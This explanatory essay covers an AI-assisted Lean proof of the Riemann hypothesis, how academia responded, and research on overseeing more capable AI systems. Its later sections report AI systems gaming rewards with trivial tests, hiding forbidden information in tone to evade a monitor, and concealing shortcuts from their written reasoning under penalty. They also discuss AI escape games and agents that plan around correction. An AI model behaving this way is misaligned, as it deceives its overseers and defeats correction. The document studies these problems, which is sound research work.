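ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If this is true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out, and the standard estimate of the number of primes below a very large number is correct in roughly the first half of its digits.

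On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. He chose the approach, adapting an argument that had settled a simpler version of the problem. Claude worked out much of the rest, including parts that used mathematics Alpöge did not know well. A written version would have filled hundreds of thousands of unreadable pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

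The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The certificate covers four questions:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
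| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

The answer to the first question is especially convincing because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement the year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code. Two of the checkers, including Breitner's con-leche, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

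The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which the certificate does not mention. These functions are related to the zeta function and help describe patterns such as how many primes end in 7. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked both results. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that he compiled every file, explained why the formal statements have the right meaning, and searched for unproved assumptions. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

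On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) at MIT recorded similar checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, since an altered library could have changed the statement's meaning. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, which is a small weakness, but other people also compiled the code and ran the checkers.

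On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a version of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be easier to read. The theorem statements had not changed. Rubinstein checked the shorter version the next day, and six kernels accepted it.

Understanding the proof took longer. With help from several AI models, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to explain the proof for the zeta function in more traditional language. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them.

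Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, produced without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgement Vakil trusted, had studied it for months and thought it looked good so far. Vakil still asked others to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps. The draft had no final verdict, whereas Alpöge's proof had received one within a day, though no reader had mastered it.

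Knowing whether a hypothesis is true is useful even to people who don't understand the proof. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming that one of the two hypotheses was true, and those theorems no longer depend on an assumption. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to give the right answer only if a generalised Riemann hypothesis held. People can use the test without understanding Alpöge's proof, though they would probably need to understand it to solve a related problem.

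### New rules for conferences and hiring

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason: authors can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them. The committee expected more papers than it could properly discuss, many of them mediocre, and feared that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. It adopted several rules as an experiment:

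- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors therefore have to stand behind their work, and reviewers can use language models without breaking confidentiality.
- An author must record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how.

Despite the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast, or perhaps many more without new rules, so it's hard to say how much difference the limit made.

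The video is meant to show whether the authors understand their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes on the main ideas and difficulties, with an author visible on screen. The policy document says that evaluation is still based mainly on the paper, but the instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A correct and important result could be rejected because its author explains it badly. An author who doesn't understand the work could also pass by rehearsing the explanation, since nobody can interrupt a recording with a question.

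Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty on how hiring committees should assess candidates. It proposes that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk. Fortnow argues that counting papers was already a poor way to judge people and that AI makes it worse. Counting papers may also reward access to expensive models. Candidates' accounts of how they used AI are of limited help, because people will word them carefully once a job depends on them.

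Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European hiring committees and funders already consider only a few papers, often three, and that this lets researchers concentrate on their best work. The theorists' limit disadvantages newcomers because established candidates can still submit any number of papers from before July 2026.

Some researchers want the profession to go further. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, urges institutions to announce at once which kinds of work they will reward. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) accepts that the publication system has urgent problems but warns senior colleagues against hoping that small rule changes will let them carry on much as before. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) asks theorists to decide first what their field is for,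 which might be creating knowledge, teaching students or solving society's problems. A committee needs some answer to that question to choose a good test. A department that mainly wants true theorems has little reason to care whether a candidate can explain them, but one that wants a teacher may value the explanation more than the theorem.

Referees used to judge correctness and understanding together, because they could check a proof only by following it. *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, January 2025) predicted that proof checkers would let referees spend less time checking correctness and more time judging whether a result deserved publication. By the end of 2026, a checker could settle whether a proof was correct once people had confirmed its formal statement, and videos and blackboard talks tested whether the author understood it.

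## Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors

A mathematician can accept a proof from an AI system without following it if a proof checker has tested every step. People also ask AI systems for business plans, security reviews of large programs and advice about long illnesses. No contest, experiment or proof checker can quickly show whether these are good, so the overseer has to judge work that may be beyond their own ability. Consistency checks can catch some mistakes, as they did in chess. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a program that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

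Human ratings are the usual alternative, and they reward whatever looks good to the rater. Researchers disagree about how to do better. Some want to keep AI systems close to what people can understand and approve. Others want to judge systems by real-world results instead of human judgement, or to use AI to make the overseer more capable.

### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano, who later helped develop training from human ratings, proposed a way to keep systems close to human judgement. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most designs instead give a system a goal and let it work out how to reach it. An approval-directed chess program would play the move its overseer thought best, which might not be the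 move most likely to win.

The weaker of the two therefore limits how good the agent's decisions can be. Christiano thought this limit less severe than it sounds, because the agent only has to predict the overseer's rating. The agent might make a decision in a moment, but it can predict how an overseer would rate that decision after hours of work with powerful computers and many assistants. The overseer might also rate small decisions inside a chess program, such as which line to examine next, and a program built from many approved decisions could play much better than the overseer. Agents that the overseer already trusted could then help judge more capable ones.

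The overseer's ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects its overseer to know whether it will collapse. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge at −1,000, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9, so the agent stays put.

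Backgammon is a good test of the proposal. An agent that relied on experts' unaided approval would have kept slotting with a roll of 4-1. An overseer with access to rollouts would have approved the better move, as Christiano hoped. But an overseer judging a business plan has nothing comparable to a rollout, even with more time to think.

Christiano wasn't sure that such an agent would be as useful as one with a goal unless its overseer was extremely powerful. He also wasn't sure that developers could build an intelligent one without it acquiring goals internally. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, says the appeal of the idea is that these agents would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors would not want them to, but that this is much harder to achieve than it sounds.

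### Feedback on each step

Developers can apply part of this idea by rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of its final answer. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less human work, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. About 3.4% of their best system's right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

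The next year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. They used the labels to train a network that picks the most promising of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, while a network trained only on final answers did so for 72.4%.

In both studies, people could tell whether a step was valid, so the results don't show what happens when steps are too hard for the labellers to judge. DeepSeek's R1-Zero reached high scores in mathematics with no feedback on individual steps, so such feedback isn't necessary for getting right answers when a program can check them. The main benefit of feedback on steps is that people can see where an argument goes wrong.

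### MONA: removing the reward for long-term plans

An agent that gets a reward for each step can still use an early step to make later rewards easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The two methods train an agent to maximise different quantities at each step:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

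MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are thorough or very simple. The agent then expects to earn 0.6 points for the program if the tests are thorough and 1 point if they are simple. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours simple tests because they lead to a total of 2 points instead of 1.6. MONA uses only the reward for the tests when training the agent to write them, so the agent gains nothing by making them too easy.

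The experiment used a version of Google's Gemini. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial to satisfy, for example because they all had the same answer. This model's recorded score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower recorded score but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

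In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the penalty but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in its tone. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more harshly than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the tone then influenced its decision. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

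In the third experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid. A camera was meant to end the game after the first box, but an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the loan task, the hidden signals returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the answers the tests expect. An overseer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, which may be difficult when the system is very capable.

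MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a program trained with MONA would struggle to find anything like AlphaGo's move 37, and might never do so, since even experts had not expected that move to be good. They don't recommend the method for current systems because they think developers can usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. Michie faced a similar trade-off when he wanted programs to stay within the human window. But restricting a system to plans people approve can also prevent mistakes. In the ring attack on KataGo, a person who knew the attack would have objected to moves that KataGo rated as winning.

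### Learning from results in the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue against using human approval as the reward. Experts rate a health plan or a proposed experiment before anyone knows its effect, so a system trained on their ratings can't discover strategies they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded rewards" that measure effects, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can still supply some of these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

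They also argue that a system trained only on human reasoning will inherit its errors. A system trained this way a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and it would have needed experiments to find a better explanation. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as an example of what experience can add. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

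Much of the record in games supports Silver and Sutton. Self-play programs overtook programs that imitated people, and some weaker programs agreed with experts more than stronger ones did. In tutoring, too, expert ratings of lesson plans poorly predicted how much students learned. But outside games, someone has to choose which results to reward. Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust that choice. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, then change the combination if the user is dissatisfied.

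Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this doesn't solve the hard part. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a machine that shakes it. One rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user. Letting users choose among a hundred such measures doesn't help if a capable agent could exploit them all.

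Developers normally fix a bad reward by stopping the agent, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works for now, but expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. He also expects agents trained this way to be indifferent to people unless someone designs a reward that makes them care, and thinks nobody knows how to do that. No experiment has tested these forecasts on systems as capable as the ones he has in mind. His point about the choice of reward doesn't depend on them, because agents have already reached goals in ways that defeated the purpose, as in Gray Swan's tests.

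Tutoring shows how much the choice of reward matters even when the agent isn't scheming. In the trial with Turkish students, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores but lowered later exam scores. A tutor rewarded for practice scores would have learned to do more of what harmed the students. Exam scores would have been a better reward, but they took longer to obtain and still left out much of what teachers want. Drug designers face a similar problem, because a binding test gives a quick result, while a patient's recovery may take years to establish.

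Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton welcome strategies that people don't understand, while the MONA researchers, also from DeepMind, treat them as a danger. He thinks both groups are right, but that MONA gives up too much because really capable systems will probably need long-term goals. If so, a developer can't get the full benefit of such strategies while having people approve each step in advance.

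### Using debate to help the overseer

A more capable overseer could approve more of what a system does. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person or weaker model acts as judge. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so the judge could correctly answer questions too hard to settle alone.

In a 2023 experiment led by Julian Michael, people debated the answers to questions about a long story that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories. The models could quote the text to support their claims, and a program checked the quotations against it.

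| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

These gains are large, but the judges mainly lacked information, and verified quotations supplied some of it. An overseer who has all the relevant information may still not understand it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It helped when the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer directly.

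Debate also relies on at least one debater noticing the mistake and exposing it. Two copies of KataGo could have debated a position with a vulnerable ring of stones without either pointing out the danger. Using debaters from different developers would reduce this risk, though they might still share errors from similar training text. Capable debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues more generally that using AI to help supervise AI is unlikely to solve the problem for the future systems he expects, which would learn continuously and have a reward written in code.

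### Weak-to-strong training

Perhaps the overseer doesn't need to judge every answer correctly. A capable model may already know how to do a task and need only enough guidance to tell which task the overseer has in mind. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, which gave a weak supervisor.
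2. They had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

The share of the performance gap recovered is:

share recovered = (result with weak supervisor − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the larger model scores 72 with weak supervision, the share of the gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. To score 72, the larger model has to disagree with its supervisor on at least 12 of every 100 questions. If it agreed on all of them, it would also score 60 and the share would be zero.

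The larger models almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

| Task | Share recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the larger model for being confident in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
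| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings |

With the largest gap between supervisor and model, rewarding confidence raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the chess puzzles, where each model had to find the first move of a known solution, larger models recovered a smaller share of the gap with a given supervisor. This trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise far more capable systems. Results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

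The larger model's agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so it had copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the larger model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned more of the errors. Stopping at the best moment would have helped, but the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the stronger model should not train on its answers for too long.

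The gains resemble those of the 1970 model that outperformed the experts it imitated, but in both cases the model may still copy its supervisor's consistent errors. Burns and colleagues warn that people's errors may be easier for future models to copy, because those models will have learned a great deal about how people think. Their own models were also trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text would exist for a task that only a superhuman system could do.

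### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the overseer becomes less capable than the system it oversees. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. They rated the models in each game with the Elo formula used in chess, and measured general ability with separate ratings based on which model's answers people prefer. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general ability is rated 400 points below that of the system it oversees.

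| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate performed best, but a judge who guessed between two answers would also be right about half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters became no better at misleading them. In the coding game, stronger attackers won more often, mainly because more of their faults worked as intended. The faults that worked were no harder to detect.

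The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model helps to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each link is easier than one big step, but every link has to hold. Suppose a game gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points over an equally able opponent, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The Elo formula then gives these results for a total gap of 400 points:

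| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Two links work better here than one or four. Without the overseer's advantage, one link would succeed 9% of the time and two only 6%. A chain is therefore useful only if the task already favours the overseer.

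The study's percentages are rough guides at best. A language model decided who had won the Wargames, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. People's preference ratings are also a doubtful measure of general ability because they partly reflect style. The more useful result is that the odds of successful oversight differ greatly between tasks, so success at overseeing one kind of work is little evidence of success at overseeing another.

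### Whether readable reasoning helps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of cheating. It is tempting to go further and penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

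| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted only the words would have thought the problem had more than halved. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

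The finding is a good reason to read a model's reasoning without training on it. Reading alone is still not enough, because about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even before the penalty had any effect. Cheng also reports that Gemini models, when asked, control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, so they may be better able to leave things out.

A readable explanation helps an overseer only if it describes what produced the answer. The loan experiment shows another way for written reasoning to mislead, since the model's summaries looked acceptable while their tone carried the forbidden information. The monitor may not have caused this, because the model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalising them. A more innocent mismatch occurred in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes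 equations, where the written proof did not match the one that Lean had checked.

### Where games and proofs are poor guides

Replacing expert judgement worked most clearly in games and formal proofs, where people could state exactly what they wanted. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go determine who has won. They could therefore let it play moves that nobody understood, because a strange move that won more games was a better move. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when the reward may be faulty. A strange strategy with a high score may then be a real discovery or a way of exploiting the fault, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

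Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-taught agents did not move from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They expect better access to real-world measurements to change this. More measurements would help, but they can't determine what the goal should be. In one MYCIN case, half of the evaluators wanted a second antibiotic and half did not. Hourly readings of the patient's temperature would not have shown them how much risk of side effects to accept.

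A system learning a game can also make mistakes without harming anyone. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games to itself, but a medical system can't try millions of treatments on patients to find out which ones fail. Training in a simulation would avoid the harm, but the system would be rewarded for whatever works in the simulation, and somebody would have to check that it also works in people.

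People can learn from a stronger system more easily in games. Four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's unusual moves had good reason to take them seriously, because programs like it had beaten the best human players. A manager who studies an AI system's unusual business plans has no such record until someone has carried out enough of them and compared the results with those of other plans.
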